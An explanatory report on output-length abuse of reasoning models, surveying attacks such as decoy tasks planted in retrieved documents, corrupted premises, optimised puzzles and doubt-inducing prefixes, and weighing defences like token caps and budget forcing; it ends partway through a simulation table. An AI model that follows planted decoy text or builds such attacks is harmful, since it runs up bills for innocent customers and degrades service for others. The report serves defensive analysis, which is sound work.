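# Defences against output-length abuse in deployed reasoning models: token budgets, rate limits and detection of inflated reasoning

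## What is output-length abuse, and who pays for it?

Output-length abuse means deliberately causing a language model to generate far more text than the task needs. The extra text uses computing time and usually costs money, often for someone other than the person who caused it. Language models have always had this weakness, but it is much greater in reasoning models, because they write out intermediate working before they answer and the length of that working depends on the input.

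A language model processes and generates text as tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. It generates output one token at a time. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the output so far to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks one and appends it. Generation stops when the model produces a special end marker or the output reaches a limit the operator has set. A reasoning model's output begins with the reasoning trace, made up of reasoning tokens, and the answer follows. Providers often hide the trace from the user or show only a summary, but the hardware still computes every token in it, and the provider usually bills for these tokens at the output rate.

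A server can count a prompt's tokens before it starts work, but it can't know how long the output will be, because whether each token is the last depends on the tokens generated before it. The prompt's length is a poor guide, since a one-line puzzle can take thousands of reasoning tokens while a question about the date on a forty-page contract may take a few dozen. Operators therefore have to set the output limit high enough for the longest legitimate job, which leaves a lot of room above the typical one. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that inflate the running cost of neural networks, gives an example from an older kind of system. Of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 had a maximum output length of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation.

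### What one request costs

To a first approximation the cost of a request is proportional to the tokens it involves:

cost ≈ c × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where c is a cost per token. In practice input is cheaper than output, because the hardware can process a prompt's tokens in parallel but has to generate output tokens in sequence. Price lists reflect the difference. Aziz and Kibria (2026), in *RecurGuard*, a paper on detecting inflated reasoning, work with Anthropic's May 2026 prices for its model Claude Opus 4.7, which were $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A customer's bill for one request was then

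bill = $5 × (input tokens / 1,000,000) + $25 × (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) / 1,000,000

Abuse of a reasoning model mostly works through the reasoning term, which can grow by thousands of tokens while the answer stays the same.

Long generations also occupy memory. The server keeps intermediate results for each token in the accelerator's memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing the whole text at every step. The cache grows by one entry per token, and the server normally frees it only when the request ends. A request with n input tokens holds n + t entries at step t, and over a run of T output tokens it takes up about nT + T²/2 entry-steps. When the output is much longer than the prompt, doubling its length roughly quadruples this total, while a fixed price per token only doubles the charge for the output.

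The cache takes its memory from a pool shared by every request on the machine. When the pool is full, new requests wait, or the server removes a running one and resumes it later. Gu and colleagues therefore count the cache among the resources whose use burdens other customers as well as the requester.

### Who pays

In direct abuse, the account holder sends a prompt designed to produce overlong output. In indirect abuse, a third party plants text with the same effect in a document, web page or file that the model reads while working for an innocent user. Aziz and Kibria point out that the attacker can use any channel that carries text into the prompt, including retrieved documents and the output of software tools, and needs no access to the model or to the developer's own instructions. Overlong output can also be accidental, when the model falls into a loop or an honest user asks something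 that turns out to be very hard.

The bill lands in different places depending on how the service charges.

| | Flat subscription | Free tier | Metered billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct abuse | The seller pays for the computation; the abuser pays only the fixed fee | The operator pays; the abuser pays nothing | The abuser pays for their own tokens |
| Indirect abuse | The seller pays; the subscriber loses time and perhaps part of a usage allowance | The operator pays; the user loses time and perhaps part of an allowance | The innocent customer pays |
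| Accidental runaway | The seller pays; the subscriber loses time and perhaps part of a usage allowance | The operator pays; the user loses time and perhaps part of an allowance | The customer pays |

The "seller" here may be the provider that runs the model or a developer who has built a product on it. Developers are in the most awkward position, because those who offer a free or flat-price chatbot but pay for each token find that longer outputs raise their costs without raising their income. For such a developer, direct abuse by an end user is as expensive as a planted document.

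Direct abuse on metered accounts is mostly self-defeating, unless the abuser is using a stolen key or is willing to pay to slow the service down for others.

Billing arrangements also determine who has a reason to prevent the abuse. Under a flat fee or a free tier, the operator saves money with every wasted token it prevents. Under metered billing, the provider sells the wasted tokens, so it has little direct financial reason to prevent them and may even profit from them for a while. It still has to worry about capacity for other customers, refunds and complaints. The customer has a strong reason to prevent the waste but is often less able to do so. When Aziz and Kibria tested two of Anthropic's models through its paid interface, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned only summaries of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.7 returned only empty blocks. A customer in that position pays for reasoning tokens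 it cannot inspect.

Output-length abuse can cause denial of service, which makes a service slow or unavailable to its users, and denial of wallet, which runs up the bill of whoever pays for the computation while the service stays up. Aziz and Kibria also use "denial of service" for a smaller event, in which a single user gets no usable answer because the model has used up its token budget on something else. They record a failure when the answer has fewer than five tokens or the generation hits its limit. One overlong generation can cause both kinds of harm, but they can also occur separately. All 30 of their attacked queries to Sonnet 4.5 still produced an answer, with about 21 times the normal output, so a customer in that situation might not notice anything wrong until the invoice arrived.

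Denial of service in the wider sense needs more than one request that uses a lot of compute. Gu and colleagues argue that the same inflation can be harmless or catastrophic, depending on how much spare capacity the system around the model has, whether limits cut the generation short, and whether a queue builds up. Most attack studies measure only changes in the model's output. To show that an attack degraded the service, an evaluation would also have to report how long other people's requests waited during the attack, including the slowest 5% and 1% of them, and how many useful requests the system completed per second.

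### Heavy requests instead of many requests

Output-length abuse exhausts computation by increasing the work each request requires. In a classical network attack, the attacker sends so many requests, or such large ones, that the target runs out of bandwidth or connections, and operators respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. Gu and colleagues stress that a single well-formed input of ordinary size can be enough for output-length abuse, so it often passes filters that check request rate or payload size.

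Suppose a service allows each account ten requests a minute. An account that uses all ten generates 240 tokens a minute at 24 output tokens per request and 160,000 at 16,000 per request, but the limit counts ten requests in both cases. The per-request figures are close to what the Opus 4.7 bill below implies.

Security researchers know this pattern from ordinary software, where a carefully chosen input can trigger an algorithm's slowest case. Gu and colleagues say the most similar attacks are those using hash collisions and regular expressions. MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, calls the general flaw "asymmetric" because an adversary can make a product consume excessive resources without having to "invest equivalent work".

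The analogy is limited. A programmer can replace a weak hash function with one whose collisions an outsider cannot predict, and legitimate users lose nothing. But customers buy reasoning models for their long reasoning, so providers cannot simply remove it. For a related reason, Gu and colleagues define their mechanism narrowly. They count an input as amplifying only if it causes much more internal work than a harmless input of the same visible size and settings, and they exclude floods, oversized inputs and questions that are naturally hard. This distinction is clear in theory, but a server cannot apply it directly from a running token count, because a legitimate request for a proof and a planted puzzle may both have reached 12,000 tokens.

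### From sponge examples to an OWASP category

The idea entered machine-learning research in 2021 with "sponge examples", inputs crafted to maximise a neural network's energy use and delay. Gu and colleagues report that these often raised both about thirtyfold on language models and, in one live test, increased a cloud translation service's response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Most of the effect on language models came from making them process and generate more tokens, which attacks still rely on today. The rest came from defeating hardware optimisations that skip zero values. A later study of this second effect could not reproduce the original results and found at most about 3% extra energy use on the image classifiers it tested.

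The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its ranked lists of software risks, included "Model Denial of Service" in its 2023 list for language-model applications. The 2025 edition replaced that entry with "Unbounded Consumption", as Sauter notes in *Beyond DoS*. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applies the term to an application that "allows users to conduct excessive and uncontrolled inferences", and lists denial of service, economic losses, model theft and service degradation as consequences.

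This category is much wider than output-length abuse and includes floods of requests, oversized inputs, and copying a model through its outputs. Output-length abuse fits loosely under two of the entry's seven examples, resource-intensive queries and denial of wallet. OWASP describes denial of wallet as the result of a "high volume of operations" and puts the loss on the provider, whereas a planted document can inflate a model's output in one reading and leave the customer with the bill. The fifteen recommended countermeasures include limits on input size and the number of requests, timeouts, and monitoring of resource use, but no explicit limit on output tokens.

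OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists unbounded consumption sixth, up from tenth. For the first time, OWASP considered real incidents alongside its experts' vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) puts the number of incidents at 7,714. The category is so broad that its rank gives little idea of how often anyone inflates reasoning on purpose.

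### Two ratios that look alike

Papers on these attacks report their size as a multiple, and the multiples do not all measure the same thing. The amplification factor compares an attacked request with a normal one:

amplification factor = tokens generated under attack / tokens generated for a comparable normal request

The ratio depends heavily on which requests count as "comparable". Gu and colleagues take the median over a set of harmless requests, fixed in advance, that share the attacked request's model, settings, hardware and type of task. They warn against choosing the baseline by its output length, because the attack would then affect the baseline it is measured against. Aziz and Kibria divide the mean attacked output by the mean clean output, which is simpler but more sensitive to a few extreme runs.

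Other papers divide the output by the length of the attacker's prompt. The survey's example is an attack named ReasoningBomb, with a reported ratio of 286.7, although the attacked queries used only six to seven times as many tokens as benign ones. Gu and colleagues explain that 286.7 is not an amplification factor, because it does not compare the attack with a harmless request. The attacked outputs averaged 18,759 tokens, so the ratio implies a prompt of about 65 tokens. If the benign prompts were equally short, ordinary answers would have ratios of 41 to 48, so a high ratio is largely the result of giving a reasoning model a short prompt.

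The ratio gives some sense of how little an attacker has to send, but prompt length is a poor measure of the attacker's cost. For a fair comparison, Gu and colleagues want both sides' costs expressed in a common unit such as money. They also want failed attempts included and the one-time cost of developing the attack kept separate from the cost of each use.

A genuine amplification factor can also mislead if the attacked runs hit a cap, because the factor is then roughly the operator's chosen cap divided by the normal output length. In one of Aziz and Kibria's results, the open model Qwen3-8B averaged 337 tokens normally and 8,192 under attack, for a reported factor of 24.3. The 8,192 figure is a power of two and evidently the cap. With a cap of 4,096, the same attack would have had a factor of about 12. With a cap of 32,768, the factor might have been as high as 97, but we can't know from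 a capped experiment whether the outputs would have ended sooner.

Short normal answers, by contrast, inflate the factor. In the same tests, Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning stage, reached a factor of 402 because its normal answers were only 14 tokens long. It generated fewer tokens under attack than Qwen3-8B did, and Aziz and Kibria dismiss the figure as an artefact.

### One bill, worked through

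Aziz and Kibria also estimated what an attack costs on a commercial model. The queries they sent to Claude Opus 4.7 contained a decoy task, an irrelevant problem added so that the model would spend its reasoning on it. At the prices above, a normal query cost about $0.00234 on average and an attacked one about $0.402, roughly 172 times as much. Output tokens rose by a factor of 676.

The cost ratio is smaller than the token ratio because the customer pays for the prompt in both cases. Nearly all of the $0.402 bill under attack must be for output, or about 16,000 tokens at $25 per million. Dividing by 676 gives about 24 tokens for a normal answer, which cost about $0.0006. The other $0.0017 of the normal bill pays for the prompt, which is around 350 tokens long. At 10,000 queries a day, the bill would be about $4,000 under attack and $23 without it.

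These figures come from three attacked queries. Aziz and Kibria call the test a qualitative smoke test and draw no statistical conclusions from it. All three queries used the whole generation budget without producing an answer. The factor of 676 therefore has both weaknesses described above, since its numerator is limited by a cap, apparently near 16,000 tokens, and its denominator is a tiny baseline. Under the same cap, a customer whose ordinary requests take 2,000 output tokens could see at most an eightfold increase.

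The dollar amount is more reliable than the ratio because, whatever the prompt contains, the output of one request cannot cost more than the cap multiplied by the output price, which was about 40 cents in this case.

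## Which inputs make a model reason too long, and by how much?

Researchers have found several kinds of input that make a model reason far longer than the task needs. Defenders can most usefully sort them by the reasoning trace each one produces, because the trace determines whether a monitor has anything to detect.

| Input | What keeps the model generating | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy task | An irrelevant problem sits next to the real request | Off-topic work on something the user never asked about |
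| Disguised question | The model has to decode the question before answering it | Decoding first, then ordinary work on the question |
| Missing or contradictory premises | No answer fits all the information given | On topic, but full of reversals and re-checking |
| Short, coherent puzzle | The problem really is hard | The same as honest work |
| Optimised text | Words found by automated search make the model less likely to stop | Literal repetition in older attacks, the same ground covered in new words in a recent one |

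The entry for disguised questions follows from how they work, not from measurements.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these attacks, sorts them into only two classes. In "overthinking", the extra text still relates to the task and the model is on course to stop. In "unbounded drift", the model loses track of the task, fails to stop, or both. Decoy tasks fit this scheme poorly, because the survey counts them as overthinking even though the model is working on a problem unrelated to the user's request.

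### Decoy tasks

*OVERTHINK* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes the best-known decoy attack, a form of indirect abuse. The attacker hides a decoy in a page or document that an application will retrieve, and words it so that it stays out of the visible answer. If the attack works, a user who asks an ordinary question still gets an ordinary reply. The attacker doesn't need access to the target model and can develop the decoy on a different one. Decoys developed on OpenAI's o1 increased the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by a factor of 12.

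In their main experiment, Kumar and colleagues tested nine models on three datasets. FreshQA consists of factual questions, which they paired with web articles. SQuAD has reading-comprehension questions about short passages, and MuSR contains multi-step puzzles set in long invented stories. They used 100 questions each from FreshQA and SQuAD and 150 from MuSR, and added a generic decoy that would fit into any document. The largest increase was for o1 on SQuAD, from 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, about 46 times as many. The model answered every question correctly with and without the decoy.

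Accuracy held up less well on MuSR's murder mysteries, where Claude 3.7's score fell from 80% to 66% and o3-mini's from 60% to 50%. The task has about 50 questions, so those drops amount to about seven and five questions.

The decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 reasoning tokens to o1's usage whatever the user had asked, so the factor of 46 is a poor guide to its effect on other applications. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on every task, and the ratio varied from 6 to 46 mainly because normal usage varied from 160 to 1,300. If the decoy added the same amount in an application whose requests normally take 5,000 reasoning tokens, it would more than double usage.

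Decoys refined by automated search lengthened reasoning more. The strongest version raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens on FreshQA. The paper reports this as 27.7 times normal, using the baseline of 560 tokens in its text, but the baseline in its table is 640, which makes it 24 times normal. The paper also appears to have swapped o4-mini's baselines for FreshQA and SQuAD.

An easy decoy problem can make a model reason for longer than a hard one. Across three models, problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923 reasoning tokens on average, while a much easier type of puzzle took 21,080. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models explore for longest when they can check their own steps. If so, a filter that flags problems humans find hard would miss some of the decoys that use the most tokens.

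### Missing and contradictory premises

A reasoning model given an unanswerable problem often keeps trying to solve it instead of pointing out the fault. In *Inducing Overthink* (May 2026), Wang, Cao and colleagues automated the search for such problems. Their software altered the logic of mathematics questions over several rounds and favoured versions that produced long, hesitant reasoning. They tested four models on three sets of problems.

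The main reported result is a 26.1-fold increase in output length on MATH, a set of competition problems, based on DeepSeek-R1's longest response under attack (12,206 tokens) and its longest normal response (467). Its average length rose by a similar factor, 24.8, from 355 tokens to 8,817. This was the largest increase among twelve combinations of model and dataset. By average length, half of the twelve showed less than a fivefold increase, and the increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple arithmetic problems was only 1.3-fold. Qwen3-Thinking had the longest average output under attack, 13,007 tokens on MATH, but this was only 3.6 times its normal length because it already averaged 3,618 tokens on the intact problems.

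Wang and colleagues describe the long outputs as full of self-contradiction and re-evaluation, not merely repetitive. For comparison, they used an existing collection of problems from which other researchers had manually removed a necessary condition. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,323 tokens on the MATH problems in that collection, about 12 times normal. A student who accidentally omits a line when copying an exercise could trigger similar reasoning, so a detector tuned to this kind of trace will flag some innocent people.

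In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested indirect abuse by planting passages with conflicting evidence, one for each question, in the document collection that a question-answering system searches. On 200 questions from each of two datasets, five commercial models used 5.3 to 24.7 times as many reasoning tokens as normal. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus went from 2,252 to 55,665 tokens on one dataset and from 3,270 to 70,575 on the other.

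Accuracy went up in all ten comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy, for example, rose from 50% to 75% on one dataset. A customer who judged the system by its answers would therefore have preferred the poisoned version. Zhang and colleagues wrote each passage to match its question closely, so the passages may have supplied useful facts that the normal search had missed.

### Puzzles that are simply hard

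Liu, Wang and colleagues (*ReasoningBomb*, 2026) studied direct abuse by people with free or flat-price accounts. They trained a language model to write short, fluent puzzles, rewarding it for puzzles likely to cause long reasoning. They sent the puzzles to ten models, including eight reasoning models. When puzzles were limited to 256 tokens, these eight generated an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens.

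Total output averaged 18,759 tokens across all ten models. The reported six- to sevenfold increase is relative to benign queries from two sets of questions. The puzzles drew about 16 times as many tokens as SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and 4.4 times as many as SimpleBench, a set of harder reasoning questions. They drew only 1.6 times as many as problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A competition problem from an honest user therefore costs the operator nearly two-thirds as much as one of the attacker's puzzles.

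The special training accounted for a modest part of the effect. Target models already used 13,904 tokens on puzzles from a language model without that training, and the training raised this by about 35%. The choice of target model made a larger difference, with GPT-5 averaging 6,783 tokens on the trained attacker's puzzles and MiniMax-M2, an open model, averaging 30,924.

These puzzles are the hardest kind of input for a monitor to flag, because the trace is a real attempt to solve the problem. Gu and colleagues exclude naturally hard questions from their definition of amplification, and many of these puzzles are close to that boundary. An attacker who submits one may differ from a mathematics student mainly in not wanting the answer.

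Liu and colleagues also simulated a server that handled one request at a time. When a tenth of the requests were attack puzzles and the token cap was about 32,000, the puzzles took 64.3% of the computing time and honest users' throughput fell by half. That share implies that each puzzle took about 16 times as long as an honest request, which matches the SimpleQA ratio because the honest requests were SimpleQA questions. If honest users had sent AIME problems instead, the ratio would have been 1.6 and the puzzles would have taken only about 15% of the time.

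### Text that delays stopping

Other attacks delay the end marker. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) showed that an automated search could find short prefixes that do this to ordinary language models such as Microsoft's Phi-3. With the paper's stronger method, 46% of runs reached the generation limit.

In *Chatter Attack* (November 2026), Miao, Cao and colleagues adapted the idea to reasoning models. Their software searches for a short prefix that makes the model start by expressing doubt and keep returning to it. The prefix can look like gibberish, but the resulting trace reads as a series of fresh attempts at the problem. Each attempt uses different words, so a detector that looks for repeated text rarely flags the trace.

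Their highest figure comes from a small, 7-billion-parameter open model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, its average output rose from 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times as many. The 16,384-token cap on the runs may have held the ratio down. The search had full access to the model's internals, and a version without that access reached 18.5 times.

The effect was much weaker when Miao and colleagues reused prefixes from small models on commercial services. OpenAI's o3 generated roughly 2 to 2.7 times its normal output, and the full-size DeepSeek-R1 only 1.2 times on GSM8K. They then ran the search against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent model with 1.6 trillion parameters, without access to the model's internals. Output on GSM8K rose 12-fold, from 240 tokens to 2,860. On three harder benchmarks the ratio was only 2.6 to 3.2, but the attack added more tokens,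 including about 7,300 per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

Unlike a good decoy, this attack often ruins the answer. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, fell from 92.5% to 16.4%. Miao and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to runs in which the model reaches its limit before giving a valid answer. Users would quickly notice these failures, even if they didn't know the cause.

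### Why each attack looks best in its own paper

The papers measure different models, tasks and kinds of access, so their largest multiples can't be used to rank the attacks. The table gives a high and a low result for each attack, using average token counts. OverThink and CODE count reasoning tokens, and the other three count output tokens.

| Attack | High result | Low result |
|---|---|---|
| OverThink | 46× (160 to 7,440; o1 on SQuAD) | 1.4× (440 to 600; DeepSeek-R1 on a MuSR task) |
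| Premise corruption | 25× (355 to 8,817; DeepSeek-R1 on MATH) | 1.3× (455 to 594; Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple arithmetic) |
| CODE | 25× (2,252 to 55,665; Qwen-Plus) | 5.3× (970 to 5,164; GPT-5.1) |
| ReasoningBomb | 16× (1,158 to 18,759; compared with SimpleQA) | 1.6× (11,926 to 18,759; compared with AIME) |
| Chatter Attack | 31.5× (424 to 13,346; 7-billion-parameter model) | 1.2× (854 to 1,060; DeepSeek-R1, reused prefix) |

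Results for the same attack vary more than the highest results differ between attacks. The choice of model and baseline can affect the result more than the choice of attack.

Direct comparisons don't settle the matter either, because each group found its rivals' attacks weak. When Kumar and colleagues tried ReasoningBomb on o1 with FreshQA questions, reasoning rose only from 920 to 1,100 tokens. They report this as 1.12 times, but their token counts give 1.2. OverThink reached 13,500 tokens in the same test. In Liu and colleagues' tests, by contrast, OverThink averaged 7,928 output tokens across the ten models, less than half of ReasoningBomb's figure. On DeepSeek-R1 it produced 1,067 tokens, little more than the 791 for an ordinary factual question. Kumar and colleagues had measured between 3,200 and 12,800 reasoning tokens on the same model with different versions of the attack. Miao and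 colleagues tested four versions of OverThink on their 7-billion-parameter model, and none did much more than double its output on GSM8K.

These results can all be correct because the attacks have different threat models. A ReasoningBomb puzzle is meant to be the whole request, and the model can ignore it if it appears in a document next to a question about something else. An OverThink decoy needs a surrounding document and a user's question, and it succeeds only if the answer stays on that question. In one exception, from Liu and colleagues' own tests, OverThink's method drew more tokens from GPT-5 than ReasoningBomb did (11,301 against 6,783).

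A defender should therefore start with the study that most resembles their own service. OverThink and CODE are closest to an application that reads web pages or shared files, while ReasoningBomb and the premise-corruption study are closer to a free chatbot with an open text box. The 31.5-fold Chatter result matters most to operators of small open-weight models, because an attacker can download the same weights and search for a prefix offline.

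### Are newer models more vulnerable?

Kumar and colleagues also compared models from different generations under attack and concluded that newer models are more vulnerable. Claude 3.7, released in February 2025, used 1,710 reasoning tokens, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900, or 2.3 times as many. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, used 2,180, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, used 3,610. The paper reports the OpenAI increase as 1.3 times, but its token counts give 1.7.

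The evidence for that is mixed. These ratios compare two models' token totals under attack, so they are not amplification factors. If Fable 5 also reasons 2.3 times as long as Claude 3.7 on ordinary questions, the two models have the same amplification factor. o3-mini and GPT-5 can be compared properly on FreshQA, because both normally used about 560 tokens there. The amplification factor rose from 3.9 for o3-mini to 6.4 for GPT-5. On SQuAD, however, GPT-5 used fewer tokens under attack than o3-mini, 2,940 against 4,900. The older o1 used 7,150 tokens under attack on FreshQA, about twice as many as GPT-5, so comparing GPT-5 with o1 instead would have shown an improvement.

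It is safer to conclude only that newer models have not become reliably resistant, and that each wasted token can cost more. At the prices Kumar and colleagues give, $4.40 per million tokens for o3-mini and $10 for GPT-5, the reasoning for one attacked FreshQA question cost about 1 cent on o3-mini and 3.6 cents on GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that the field lacks research on how these problems change as models become more capable.

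### Evidence from live services

Several of these groups attacked commercial models through their public interfaces, so the weakness almost certainly exists in deployed systems. It is much less clear whether anyone has exploited it to harm a live service. The survey's real-world example is the launch of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, when heavy ordinary traffic and long reasoning used up the available computing capacity and disrupted the service. This was not an attack, and the survey's source for it is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

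Liu and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that users' extra politeness was costing the company tens of millions of dollars. His remark is also about ordinary use, and OWASP's incident count is too broad to settle the question.

The case for defences therefore rests mainly on controlled experiments, which show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it. A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that these attacks are rare, because many of them would be hard to recognise from outside. OverThink usually leaves the answer intact, and answers were better with CODE's planted passages. A puzzle sent from a subscription account looks like a difficult problem from an ordinary customer.

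## What does a cap on reasoning tokens prevent, and what does it cost users?

A token cap limits how many tokens one request can generate, whatever the prompt contains. The server only has to count tokens, so the cap works even when an abusive puzzle looks like a student's homework. Gu and colleagues contrast caps with detectors, which make classification errors that an attacker can study and exploit. A cap makes no such errors because it doesn't classify requests. However, it cuts short responses to legitimate requests that need more tokens than it allows. The operator controls how much this affects users by choosing the limit, and an attacker can't make the effect worse.

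### Stopping the run or closing the reasoning

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to stop generation when the token count reaches the limit. The user then gets whatever the model has written, which doesn't include an answer if the model was still reasoning.

The alternative is to end the reasoning early and make the model answer. A reasoning model writes a special marker between its reasoning trace and its answer. When the trace reaches the limit, the serving software inserts this marker itself, and the model starts its answer as though it had finished reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced this technique in *s1* and called it "budget forcing". They also used it in reverse, adding the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop so that it carried on reasoning.

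Budget forcing gives the user an answer but limits only the reasoning trace, so an attack can inflate the answer instead. In tests by Liu and colleagues, AutoDoS, an attack that uses prompts of about 5,200 tokens, made the open model Nemotron 3 Nano generate an average of 20,154 tokens, of which only 927 were reasoning tokens. A 4,000-token limit on reasoning would have barely shortened these runs. The operator needs a second limit on the answer, which caps a run's total output at the sum of the two limits.

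The limit also has to cover the combined length of all the reasoning traces a request starts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1, a later version of the s1 models, which combines budget forcing with majority voting, where the model attempts a problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. If each attempt is capped at 4,000 tokens, eight attempts can still use 32,000.

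Budget forcing requires writing into the model's output during generation, which the operator of an open model can do but OpenAI's customers can't, because its service never returns the reasoning text or lets them edit it. They can instead set a limit that stops the run, or ask for less reasoning through an effort setting.

### What the providers' limits cover

Providers offer several settings that look like caps, and not all of them are.

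| Service and setting | What it covers | Hard stop? | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, `max_output_tokens` | Reasoning, visible answer and hidden formatting tokens | Yes | The response has the status "incomplete"; the customer pays for the tokens generated |
| Anthropic, `max_tokens` | Reasoning and answer | Yes | The run stops; the customer pays for the full reasoning |
| Anthropic, `budget_tokens` (older models only) | Reasoning | No, a target | The run can continue up to `max_tokens` |
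| vLLM, an open serving system, maximum output tokens | Reasoning and answer | Yes | The run stops; the operator has already done the computation |

OpenAI warns in its current guide to reasoning models that a run can reach the limit before producing any visible text, so a customer may pay for input and reasoning and receive nothing. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first using these models, then adjusting the figure with experience. A run also ends as "incomplete" if it fills the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle at once.

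In an older version of Anthropic's documentation, *extended thinking*, `budget_tokens` was the maximum number of tokens Claude could use for reasoning. The limit applied to the full trace, even though the customer saw only a summary. In the current version, *Extended thinking*, the budget is a target, and `max_tokens` is the hard ceiling on total output. Claude models numbered 4.7 and later reject requests that include `budget_tokens`, so their customers have an effort setting and one hard limit that covers reasoning and answer together.

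A run that hits the token limit returns "max_tokens" as its stop reason, according to *anthropic adaptive thinking*, a third party's notes on the documentation. An application can check for this and tell the user that the run was cut short instead of showing a blank reply.

Liu and colleagues set Gemini 3 Pro a budget of 32,000 reasoning tokens and a limit of 64,000 tokens for total output. Its reasoning under attack averaged about 20,600 tokens, so the results can't show whether Google enforces the reasoning budget strictly. For Nemotron, which they ran on vLLM, they set a single limit of 32,768 tokens. In response to puzzles of up to 128 tokens, it produced an average of 32,530 tokens with very little variation between runs, which is consistent with a hard stop.

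Developers have reported capped runs that returned nothing useful. In *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes responses that contained reasoning items but no message, although the usage count showed output tokens. In another thread, *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, a user of OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface describes requesting a reply that would reliably take about 500 tokens. Requests capped at 300, 400 and 500 tokens all returned no text, and the usage figures counted every token as reasoning. These are individual reports, but OpenAI itself warns about the first problem.

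Even on trivial jobs, hidden reasoning can use up the tokens needed for the visible text. Docker, which makes software for packaging and running applications, notes that older OpenAI reasoning models always reason internally and that this counts towards the token limit. Its agent software therefore raises the limit automatically for small internal tasks such as writing a title.

### Limits that save no computation

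A limit reduces computation only if it applies before the compute-heavy work happens. Gu and colleagues distinguish "admission caps", which limit the work entering a compute-heavy stage, from "emission caps", which limit the results leaving it. Their main example is software that finds objects in camera images. The software first proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them to remove duplicates. An attacker can slow it down by making it propose thousands of boxes. Limiting the number of boxes that enter the comparison stage reduces the work, but limiting the number in the final list does not, because the software has already made all the comparisons by then.

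In a language model, a cap on output tokens also caps computation during generation, because the model runs one step of computation for each output token. A 4,000-token cap therefore stops generation after at most 4,000 steps. It doesn't limit the computation needed to process the prompt, which happens before the model generates anything.

Limiting what the user sees doesn't reduce the cost of generating a response. A developer who trims a reply to 500 words after receiving it has still paid for the whole reply. Hiding the reasoning or replacing it with a summary saves nothing either, and producing the summary may add some work.

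Timeouts are a borderline case of a token cap because they limit elapsed time, which depends on server load as well as the number of tokens. They save computation only if they cancel the run on the server. If the user's software merely stops waiting, the model may continue generating. Long reasoning can also hit timeouts by accident. Anthropic advises customers to use its batch service for reasoning budgets above 32,000 tokens because such requests can exceed time limits and limits on open connections.

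Of the methods Gu and colleagues compare, only a limit that the software enforces while the model runs guarantees a maximum length. They point out that a model told to "be brief" may exceed the length it was asked for, and that a malicious client can remove or change the instruction. Training a model to reason more briefly lowers the average length but doesn't guarantee a maximum under attack.

### The most that one request can cost

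Aziz and Kibria used a price of $25 per million output tokens in their cost estimate. At that price, a cap of 32,000 tokens limits the output cost of a request to $0.80, and a cap of 4,000 tokens limits it to $0.10. An application that handles 10,000 requests a day would spend at most $8,000 a day on output with the first cap and $1,000 with the second, even if every request were an attack.

The lower cap reduces memory use proportionally more than it reduces the customer's bill. By the earlier formula for the memory a request occupies over its whole run, a request with a 350-token prompt uses about 56 times as much memory at 32,000 output tokens as at 4,000, but the customer pays only eight times as much for the output. A provider that charges per token therefore has a reason to limit very long runs, even when the customer is willing to pay for them.

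Without an explicit cap, the context window still sets a limit. Liu and colleagues write the length of a run as the smallest of three numbers:

tokens generated = min(cap, context window − input tokens, natural length)

The natural length is where the model would have stopped on its own. An attack tries to increase that length until the cap or the context window stops the model. The context window is a very loose limit on spending. According to Anthropic's older documentation, reasoning interleaved with tool use could fill the entire 200,000-token window, which would cost $5 at $25 per million tokens.

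The cap on output doesn't limit the cost of input. At $5 per million input tokens, a 100,000-token document adds $0.50 to the bill, five times the maximum output cost under a 4,000-token cap. Retries can also undo much of the saving. If an application responds to each truncated run by doubling the cap and trying again, from 4,000 tokens up to 16,000, an attack that exhausts every attempt uses 28,000 output tokens, or $0.70. Costs add up in the same way, on a larger scale, when an agent makes many calls, each within its own cap.

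### What a cap does for other users

The most direct evidence on how caps protect other people's requests comes from Liu and colleagues' server simulation, which also produced the earlier result at a 32,000-token cap. They modelled one copy of a model running on eight Nvidia A100 accelerators. Each request occupied all eight, and the server took requests in order of arrival. Legitimate traffic was 100 SimpleQA questions. They replaced 1% to 10% of these with attack puzzles from a set of ten, and ran the simulation at four different caps.

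| Token cap | Attackers' share of compute with 1% malicious requests | With 5% | With 10% | Honest requests per minute, with no attack and with 10% malicious | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.3% | 15.2% | 27.4% | 9.65 to 6.90 | 28.5% |
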